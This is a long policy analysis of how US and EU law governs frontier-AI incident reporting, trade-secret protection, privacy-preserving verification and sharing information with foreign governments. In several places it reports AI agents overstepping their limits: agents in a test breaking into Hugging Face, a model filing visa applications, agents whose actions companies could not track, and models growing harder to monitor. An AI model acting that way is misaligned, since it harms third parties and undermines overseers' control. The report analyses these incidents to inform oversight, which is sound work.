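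Other states are watching the case because, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, a broad ruling that applied strict scrutiny could also endanger the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organisation filed a brief against xAI, expects California to win.

The Supreme Court may change the rules, as the drug companies have asked it to hear the Oregon case. One question they raise is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries have no reasonable expectation of keeping their trade secrets (SCOTUSblog, *PhRMA v. O'Day*, 2026). On 22 June 2026 the Court asked the federal government for its opinion (Moreno, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*, 2026).

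### When the recipient is a foreign government

If an American official leaks a developer's secrets to an American rival, a court can order the rival to stop using them and pay damages, but a foreign government is generally immune from such a suit. Once a foreign government has the data, no American court can make it return the data or stop it from sharing them with its own companies. The developer might win compensation from the US government, but only if it could show that officials had broken a promise, and a judge would then have to estimate what its lost lead over rivals was worth.

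When Congress opened pesticide safety data to the public in 1978, it also forbade the EPA to knowingly give the data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the owner's consent. Anyone who wants to inspect the data must first affirm that they will not pass the data to such a company.

The law sometimes requires a recipient to pass information on. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to tell the government within two days about flaws they find in their network products. Microsoft used to send Chinese security firms advance warning of flaws in its software, with sample code showing how to exploit them. In August 2025, after a hacking campaign against its SharePoint software and speculation that the warnings had leaked, Microsoft said it had stopped giving the code to firms in countries with such reporting rules. It now sends them a written description instead.

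Security law can rule out a transfer altogether. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information on the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private company produces it. If a developer tests whether its model can help design a warhead, the model's answers may fall under that law. The US government may share such information only with states with which it has a special agreement, and it has none with China. China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars companies from giving data stored in the country to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval.

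### How much is really secret?

Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, compare California's training data summaries to the list of ingredients on a food packet, and note that food, drug and car companies all fought disclosure rules that later became routine. Both writers belong to the organisation that opposes xAI in court, but evidence from Oregon supports them. By May 2020 drug companies had claimed 4,865 trade secrets in 1,112 reports to the state, and by December 2023 the total number of claims had passed 10,500. A claim costs a company almost nothing, while an official who rejects one risks a lawsuit. Oregon has never published anything that a company claimed as a trade secret.

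xAI's behaviour also weakens its case. One day after suing, it posted a short disclosure that, by its own account, revealed no secrets. OpenAI's summary likewise describes its data only in broad categories, such as public material and information from users.

However, courts have protected some of these secrets. In copyright cases, judges have issued orders that keep AI training data from being published. *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) also weakens California's comparison with ingredients. In that case, another federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies submit their ingredient lists for possible publication. The judges thought the law would take the companies' trade secrets without compensation.

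The strength of a trade secret objection depends on the record. A company that calls the time and place of an incident a trade secret is probably trying to avoid embarrassment. The recipe for a training mixture would help a rival a great deal, and prompts that defeat a safeguard would also help an attacker. Secrecy is therefore a much better reason to withhold full logs, which can contain such prompts, than to withhold a short notice of an incident.

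### Sharing less, or sharing under conditions

A company's consent removes most of the legal difficulty. In 2003 Microsoft agreed to let the Chinese government examine the source code of Windows under controlled conditions because it wanted to keep selling Windows to Chinese officials, and in 2016 it opened a centre in Beijing for these examinations. American frontier developers have less to gain from consenting because they have largely kept their services out of mainland China. Asking for consent during an incident also takes time, so a contract could list in advance the few facts that the government may pass on without asking again.

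A government could also share only summaries, but totals hide little when they cover few companies. If two developers have 11 incidents between them, each can work out the other's number by subtracting its own. Graded confidentiality markings, like those the OPCW uses, protect a company only if the recipient obeys them.

Some regulators share company data with foreign counterparts under confidentiality agreements. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may give unpublished company data to a foreign regulator that shows it can protect the data and promises in writing not to release them. In 2017 the FDA agreed to let European regulators see complete reports of its factory inspections, including trade secrets. Article 78 of the EU AI Act permits similar exchanges with foreign authorities that have made confidentiality arrangements.

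Such agreements depend on the relationship between the two governments. A 1994 American law allows antitrust officials to exchange confidential evidence with their foreign counterparts, but in its first 25 years it produced one agreement, with Australia. The United States and China would start with much less trust.

A neutral body could examine the data and tell both governments only its conclusions, as the IAEA largely does. For frontier AI this is still a proposal. The closest working example served only one country. From 2010 the Chinese company Huawei paid for a centre near Oxford where staff with British security clearance examined the code in its telecoms equipment. The centre's British-led oversight board reported in 2018 that it could give only limited assurance, partly because staff could not confirm that the code they had examined was what British networks were running. An AI inspector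 would have the same trouble confirming that the tested model was the one in use.

### Proving a fact without showing the data

Some methods let a company prove one fact without disclosing the rest of its data. The simplest is a hash function, a tool software companies use every day to turn a file into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can reconstruct a long log from the string. A developer could give a foreign government the string for its incident log on the day of the incident. If inspectors saw the log months later, they could run the same function and check that the strings matched. Like the mailbox at an enrichment plant, this method can expose later changes to the log but not entries that were false when written.

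Companies can also add up their figures without revealing them. Suppose developers A, B and C had 4, 9 and 2 serious incidents. Each developer splits its number into three parts, choosing two at random and setting the third so that all three add up to its number. It keeps one part and sends one to each of the other two developers.

| | Part held by A | Part held by B | Part held by C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
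| A's number | 61 | −40 | −17 | 4 |
| B's number | −12 | 30 | −9 | 9 |
| C's number | 25 | −31 | 8 | 2 |
| Sum | 74 | −41 | −18 | 15 |

Each developer adds the parts it holds and announces only that sum. Anyone can then add the announced sums to get the total, 74 − 41 − 18 = 15. A holds the number 25 from C but cannot tell from it how many incidents C had. If A and B combine their own figures, they can still work out C's from the total, and the method does not prevent C from entering a false number. In 2016 dozens of employers in Boston pooled their payroll figures in a similar way for a study of the pay gap between men and women.

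A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A developer could in principle prove that a particular model gave particular answers in a safety test, without showing anyone the weights. Some cryptocurrencies already use such proofs for payments. For AI, the difficulty is the amount of computing they need. Researchers at the University of Waterloo reported in 2024 that they could prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights in just under 15 minutes. At that speed, a test of 2,000 such runs would take about three weeks on the same equipment, and frontier models are much larger.

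Arms control experts tried a physical version of the same idea. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed instruments to measure plutonium from a nuclear weapon behind a barrier and show the inspector only a green or red light. They built prototypes, but the governments never put the system into use.

Some AI chips can now run a program in a sealed-off area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to see into, and sign a statement of which program ran. Cloud companies already sell this service. A test could work the same way, taking in the model and the questions and releasing only a score. Using it between governments is still only a proposal. In October 2025 American researchers showed that someone with physical access to a machine could extract its signing keys with equipment costing less than $1,000, and a developer has physical access to its own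 machines. Beijing would also have to trust a signature from a chip that an American company designed.

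## United States: reporting duties for AI developers

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 required AI developers to report to the Commerce Department on their most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later.

### A Korean War law applied to AI

An executive order cannot create duties for private companies unless a statute supports it. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to help the government steer industry during the Korean War. Section 705 lets the president obtain information from "any person" by regulation, subpoena or otherwise to administer the Act. This includes information for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. The Commerce Department had used this power for decades to survey industries such as shipbuilding.

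Under the 2023 order, a company that was developing a covered model, or intended to, had to report three things:

- its training plans, and how it protected training from theft and tampering;
- who held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous.

Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and power. Incidents were not on the list.

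The order covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or single steps of arithmetic. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. A cluster counted if fast connections joined its machines and it could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. The two main thresholds fit together:

10²⁶ operations ÷ 10²⁰ operations per second = 1,000,000 seconds, or about eleven and a half days

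A cluster at the threshold could therefore train a covered model in under two weeks if it ran at its full theoretical speed. Real clusters reach only part of that speed, so a month or more would be realistic.

In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce had begun using the power. That September the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also collects declarations from chemical plants, proposed a permanent rule. A company would have to notify BIS every quarter if it had carried out a training run above 10²⁶ operations or planned one within six months. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have to answer within 30 days. The bureau expected the rule to apply to no more than 15 companies.

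Critics doubted that section 705 allowed the reporting rule. They argued that an industry survey is a study with an end, whereas quarterly reports on safety tests amount to continuous regulation, which Congress had never authorised. The doubts grew in June 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Two points support the rule: the Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, and the armed forces need to know whether the models they buy are reliable. No court ever decided the question, so I am not sure which side would have won.

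Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, hours after returning to office (Associated Press, *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*, 2026). BIS never issued a final rule. The revocation withdrew the president's instruction to use section 705 but did not change the statute.

### What the states require

Three states have since passed laws on frontier developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while those close to what the companies already did became law.

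California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its threshold of 10²⁶ operations comes from Biden's order. Every developer above the threshold must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, which explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use only in-house.

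A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. However, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts as an incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which helps explain why California officials judged that breach to be below the threshold.

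Companies may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security in the documents they publish. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. The public cannot use California's records law to obtain incident reports. A violation can cost a company up to $1 million.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois's SB 315 also requires an outside audit. CSIS notes that legislators in California and New York had considered such a requirement and dropped it.

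California may go further. In November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for state-set safety standards, wider incident reporting and a power to order immediate shutdowns, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Licensed outside examiners would give state regulators unredacted findings. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the recommendations are not binding until the legislature acts.

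### Why California cannot answer Beijing

A US state office may therefore hold the only official report of an incident that worries a foreign government. The US Constitution bars states from making treaties and requires them to get Congress's consent for any agreement or compact with a foreign power. In international practice, a president, a foreign minister or someone with their authority speaks for the country, not a governor.

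The Supreme Court has struck down a state disclosure law because it interfered with diplomacy. In 1999 California required insurers doing business in the state to disclose policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their heirs could make claims. Meanwhile, President Clinton agreed with Germany on a settlement that relied on insurers cooperating voluntarily. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Court held by five votes to four that California's law had to give way to the president's policy.

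SB 53 is less vulnerable to preemption than the law struck down in *Garamendi*, since it concerns the safety of products that companies develop and sell in California today. But if a president promised another government that AI developers would report only voluntarily, a developer could cite *Garamendi* against a state law that required reporting.

US states can still cooperate with foreign governments in limited ways. California linked its carbon market with Quebec's, and in 2020 a federal judge rejected the Trump administration's claim that this was unconstitutional. SB 53 lets state officials send incident reports to the federal government after they consider the risks to trade secrets and national security. It does not mention foreign governments. A report could reach the State Department through the federal government, though perhaps more than two weeks after the incident.

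### Washington's voluntary year

The federal government's interest in frontier models revived in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software flaws by itself. A draft executive order in May would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before other trusted partners received it, while some in the industry wanted 14 days. The order Trump signed on 2 June allowed up to 30 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Developers choose whether to take part (Newsday, 2026).

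Foreign governments cannot easily judge what this scrutiny is worth. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework behind the order (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI regulation, also argues that participation is less voluntary than it looks. In June the administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls this a de facto licensing scheme. If that is right, the government can delay a model without any published rule on what its developer must disclose.

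On 29 September Trump and executives from six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its four commitments:

- controls that monitor models during training and use;
- an internal team to check that the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor;
- a committee of the company's board to receive reports from the team and the auditor.

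The reports go no further than the companies' boards. The four commitments do not include telling the government about an incident, and the signatories accepted only that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law "over time".

Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, an interagency group under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. The deadline is 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement on 4 October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts from the adoption of the group's charter on 15 October, which would make the deadline 12 February. Either way, the report is due after the new Congress meets.

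After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications that its model had filed, the Force's leaders warned that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated, but they named no penalty. The Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting. Instead, it put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents.

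On 17 October Clayton used the visa case to explain why the Force was considering mandatory reporting. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI systems that hack websites, as quoted by MeriTalk (2026). The only written guidance then was ten voluntary practices from three federal agencies. According to *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026), they concern agents working on long tasks with little supervision, especially unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. The agents in the Hugging Face breach fit this description well.

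By November the Force was offering incentives. Officials at a White House meeting on 12 November urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents over the next 12 months, because fear of regulatory action might keep companies from sharing important information. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk (2026) attributes this account to Bloomberg, which relied on an unnamed official. Federal restraint would not stop states from taking legal action, and California's attorney general sued OpenAI four days after the meeting.

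Separately, the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force in November to coordinate prosecutions. On 3 December, the department issued guidance for prosecutors on assessing how well companies control the AI they develop or use (Department of Justice, 2026). According to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026), the announcement of this guidance stresses continuous monitoring and independent testing but creates no new crime. Companies that follow the guidance will have better records, which investigators could request.

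American developers voluntarily told the government that their models had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. After assessing the matter with the companies, three federal agencies publicly announced on 2 December that the advances posed no immediate and widespread threat. The agencies did not name the affected systems, as The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports. Withholding the names makes sense while the weaknesses remain, but it prevents foreign governments from checking the agencies' assurance.

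### The bills in Congress

Three House bills from the summer of 2026 would create a federal duty to report incidents, but they define an incident differently. The table shows how each definition, and California's, applies to the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal test of agents that included an unreleased model.

| Law or bill | Who receives the report | Would the breach count? |
|---|---|---|
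| California's SB 53 (in force) | Office of Emergency Services | No, according to state officials |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Commerce Department | Arguable, because it excludes some behaviour in tests |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Probably not, because it excludes structured testing |
| FRONTIER Act | A new under secretary in the Commerce Department | Probably, as a loss of control |

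Representative Nathaniel Moran's House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would do the most to help a government that needs facts quickly. Developers would have seven days to report an incident, or less if serious harm was imminent, and would have to send updates as they learned more. The bill also covers near misses that the developer's safeguards did not prevent. The Commerce Department could subpoena records and fine a company up to $2 million for each day of a violation.

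Under the bill, nobody could use an honest report as evidence against the developer that filed it, although a prosecutor or plaintiff could still build a case from other sources. The bill would also exempt the reports from public records requests. It would allow Commerce to share reports with other US agencies, but it does not expressly permit sending them abroad. To justify doing so, Commerce could cite a clause that preserves its power to use the information against threats to national security or public safety, but Congress permitted such sharing much more clearly in its chemical weapons law.

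The AI Kill Switch Act would give developers 15 days to report and let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill was introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but that its definition may not cover that breach.

The FRONTIER Act is the broadest of the three. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and place more duties on larger companies. The *FRONTIER Act* (House of Representatives, 2026) would count any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from models that they use only internally. The largest would have to give a licensed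 outside examiner access to unredacted records at any time.

In return, the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in the same areas. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the kind of law this clause targets. The bill went to committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by early September.

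Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan was reworking the bill to expand incident reporting and might proceed without Obernolte. Her outline of 19 November would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, but she had not published a new text by 26 November. Obernolte hopes to pass a different AI bill, from the summer, before the new Congress meets on 3 January, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026). The bill it describes would give the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, nearly seven times its reported budget. That bill is probably the Great American AI Act, the June draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew. The draft would write the centre into law, according to DLA Piper's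 *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The centre's new name, which the NSA (2026) used in October, is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The new Democratic majority may not be enough to pass a law. Democrats will have 56 senators, four short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster, the Senate's delaying tactic. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, that would require 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks mandatory incident reporting to Congress is among the few measures that might attract that many Republicans.

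### Would a federal statute help?

Supporters of a federal statute want one for different reasons. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office stresses a single national standard instead of a patchwork of state rules. Anthropic's own draft bill would require incident reports to the Commerce Department and override some state laws, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under the bill, the government could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge. ARI wants the government to set standards because, it argues, each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. It also wants firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026).

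For a government that wants to reassure others, the main advantage of a federal statute is that it could compel a company to report, protect the company when it does, and authorise officials to send specified facts to another country. An executive order cannot safely do all of this by itself, and a US state legislature has no authority over foreign relations.

Industry critics object to the audits and data-sharing requirements in the House proposals, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Michael warned in November that without a clear framework, "535 legislators" could write a regulation that "could kill the industry". He promised that the Force would soon publish a list of the laws that already apply to AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. It is not clear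 whether the Force published the list.

These objections are much weaker against a simple duty to report incidents. A company that has lost control of an agent needs to investigate anyway, and a short notice to one federal office is a small burden compared with a yearly audit. Preemption is a more serious worry, because a weak federal law could override stronger state duties. ARI therefore opposes any preemption unless the federal law meets minimum conditions. Congress could avoid this problem by leaving state reporting laws in place, but a developer might then have to report the same incident to the federal government, California, New York and Illinois.

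A reporting duty could also make companies less candid. If every odd result might have to go to the government, engineers may write fewer of them down. Moran's ban on using reports as evidence reduces that risk, but a court could still obtain the company's internal notes.

### What an official could demand today

Suppose in December 2026 the Chinese government asks the US government whether an American developer's AI agent is inside the network of a Chinese port. No federal statute specifically requires the developer to report the agent's presence there, so US officials would have to look for a more general power to obtain the information.

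The Commerce Department could try section 705 of the Defense Production Act again. That part of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, so the department must first check that it is still in force. Questioning a single company does not require clearance from the White House budget office, as surveying ten or more would. Refusing to answer can bring a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. However, the company could argue that one incident in a foreign port has little to do with the capacity of American industry, which would revive the old doubts about the power. If the company did answer, the Act would keep confidential information secret unless the president decided that withholding it was contrary to the interest of national defence. That exception might allow a president to share the answer legally with other states.

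The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to file special reports under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, even without accusing them of anything. It used this power in January 2024 to question OpenAI, Anthropic and three of their investors about their partnerships. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the Force's leaders, but companies usually get weeks to reply. The commission's remit is also competition and consumer protection. A 2006 law lets it share some files with foreign law enforcement bodies, mainly in cases of fraud and deception.

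Prosecutors have stronger tools if they suspect a crime. A grand jury can subpoena the developer's logs to investigate whether anyone broke the law against computer hacking, though the law is unsettled on when a company is criminally liable for what its agent did. Grand jury secrecy then restricts what officials may pass on. China could also request evidence under the mutual legal assistance agreement it signed with the United States in 2000, and an American judge could order the company to produce it. The agreement covers criminal cases, and such requests often take months.

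Securities rules require publicly traded developers to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October. The rules concern attacks on a company's own systems, so they might not apply if a developer's agent broke into someone else's.

An official who needs an answer the same day has to call the company. Agencies that test its models under contract may know whom to call, and the company will often cooperate, as Anthropic did over the visa forms, but it may lawfully decline. If it answers, knowingly lying to a federal agency about anything material is a crime under section 1001 of Title 18 of the US Code, punishable by up to five years in prison. An honest mistake is not a crime, and in the first hours of an incident the company may not yet know what its agent has done.

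## European Union: powers to demand information from model providers

The European Union has the kind of statute that the United States lacks, the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), adopted in 2024. It applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model on the Union's market, wherever the company is based. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks and be built into other firms' products. The rules for these models bind companies directly, as Euratom's nuclear rules do, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces them through its AI Office. A provider from outside the Union must appoint a representative inside it, who keeps the model's documentation and deals with the AI Office.

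### What a provider owes

The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, although providers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market. Providers must write technical documentation covering the model's design, training methods, data sources and the amount of computing used in training. They keep this documentation themselves and give it to the AI Office on request. They must also publish a summary of their training data, much as California requires.

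Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that it will. Developers budget their computing power in advance, so they usually know early. Suppose a company plans a run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations on a cluster that manages 10¹⁹ a second:

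3 × 10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁹ = 3,000,000 seconds, or about 35 days

If the company files within two weeks of starting training, the Commission learns of the model three weeks before training ends. This is closer to advance notice of a missile launch than anything in American law, but only the Commission receives it. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models, which other governments can read.

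Providers of these models must also test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment.

### What the Code of Practice adds

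The Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Providers of systemic-risk models that sign the third chapter send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model's risks. The chapter also gives deadlines for reporting incidents, counted from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement:

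| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. The second row matters most for the events of 2026 because, unlike California's rules on stolen weights and loss of control, it applies even if no one is hurt.

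OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, when its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code went far beyond the Act. The first list of signatories included no major Chinese developer.

A company that refuses to sign the Code still has to obey the Act, but it can choose another way of showing that it does. Some duties are therefore less certain than they sound. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, has described testing by outside experts as an obligation under the Act, but CSIS notes that the Act's text does not require third-party evaluations. The requirement comes from the Code, so the Commission would find it harder to enforce against Meta, which refused to sign, than against OpenAI, which signed.

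### From a letter to a fine

The Commission could not enforce any of this until 2 August 2026. It now has four powers, and it will usually start with the first.

1. It can request information. The European Commission's *Article 91* page gives the text, which covers the technical documentation and any other information needed to judge whether the provider complies. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company may reply through its lawyers but remains responsible for what they send.

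2. It can evaluate the model itself. It may do this if the answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. Detailed rules followed in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Evaluators may ask for the weights, the source code and the machines that host the model, with as much access as the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of what the evaluators do, which stops a company from learning the test questions.

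3. It can order changes. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with the Act or reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before it has opened formal proceedings.

4. It can fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage takes over once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. The company first gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings.

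These powers reach further into a company's technology than any American law now in force. Articles 91 and 92 cover documents and access to models, but not entry to a company's offices or interviews with its engineers. The AI Office therefore has to know what to ask for, unlike Euratom inspectors, who can visit a site and count the uranium themselves.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Each was titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that under the Act's neighbouring rules on AI systems, nobody has to answer a "simple" request, although a false answer can bring a fine. Article 91, which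 covers model providers, makes no such distinction and says that the provider "shall supply" the information, so the first letters were binding. In practice, the Commission would send a second request before fining a company for not answering, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

The Commission sent two sets of information requests. One went to developers of the most advanced models and asked how they prevented people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside testers, what they did with outsiders' safety advice, and how they monitored models after release. The other, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reported that the Commission did not disclose the recipients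 or where they were based. The Arabic news site Arab48 wrote that they included Chinese companies. If so, the EU is asking American and Chinese developers the same kinds of questions under the same law, which neither the United States nor China can do.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents that the AI Office found insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* without verifying it. By 9 November, Virkkunen said, all the companies had replied to the safety questions and the AI Office was analysing the answers, which it has not published.

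On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, which of them affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

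Virkkunen explained to Portuguese journalists that companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Either some developers failed to report incidents they should have reported, or the duty does not cover everything the Commission wants to know. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as adding that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. In those cases, they could not give the Commission the information even if the law required it.

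Some headlines in October described the Commission as investigating the two companies. In November, Virkkunen still described requests as the first step and said investigations could follow.

### Tests that go wrong

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Lawyers Constantin cites think this exempts laboratory tests, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were in a test.

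*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out arguments for and against applying the Act to models that a company uses only in-house. The case for covering them is fairly strong where the model, or an earlier version of it, is already on sale. Virkkunen says that the rules apply throughout a model's life, and the Code calls for signatories to assess risks before and after release. Under the Act's introductory recitals, a company's internal use falls outside the market only if it doesn't affect people's rights, and an agent that breaks into someone else's network plainly might affect them. But the exclusion for internal use fits well when a wholly new model has never left the laboratory, and a court could side with the developer.

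This is a serious weakness for other states. Most of the incidents that alarmed them in 2026 began in tests, and the company could dispute its duty to report when a foreign government most wanted the facts. So far the companies have answered instead of going to court.

### Whom Brussels may tell

Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and any outside experts to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, including source code. They may ask only for data they strictly need, and must keep it secure and delete it when they no longer need it.

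The fifth paragraph of the article lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries". The exchange must be necessary and comply with international and trade agreements, and the other country must have made a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. The paragraph does not require the company's consent. An American official who wanted to send the same information abroad would have to find an exception to the Trade Secrets Act.

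Such clauses are common in EU law, and the Cyber Resilience Act, on the security of digital products, has a nearly identical one. They work in other industries. EMA's *Confidentiality arrangement with MFDS of Republic of Korea* describes how European and Korean medicines regulators have been able since April 2024 to share inspection information and unpublished data on drugs still under evaluation.

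No arrangement of this kind appears to exist for AI. The nearest is an AI safety agreement that the AI Office made with Singapore in November 2024, which provides for information exchange and joint testing. Nothing in the two sides' announcements suggests that it covers companies' confidential data. In the autumn, France proposed a wider arrangement, a G7 group that would test advanced models and share information on incidents. The attempt failed when the United States declined to join the other six members in a statement and asked them to wait for its own assessment, according to UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026). France planned to try again in December.

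Even with an arrangement in place, the words "regulatory" and "necessary" in the paragraph would cause trouble. "Regulatory" fits a medicines agency well, but the British and American institutes that test AI models do not regulate anyone, and neither does a foreign ministry. "Necessary" most naturally means necessary for enforcing the Act, and sending a file to Beijing to calm a crisis would stretch that meaning.

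### Knowing more than Washington

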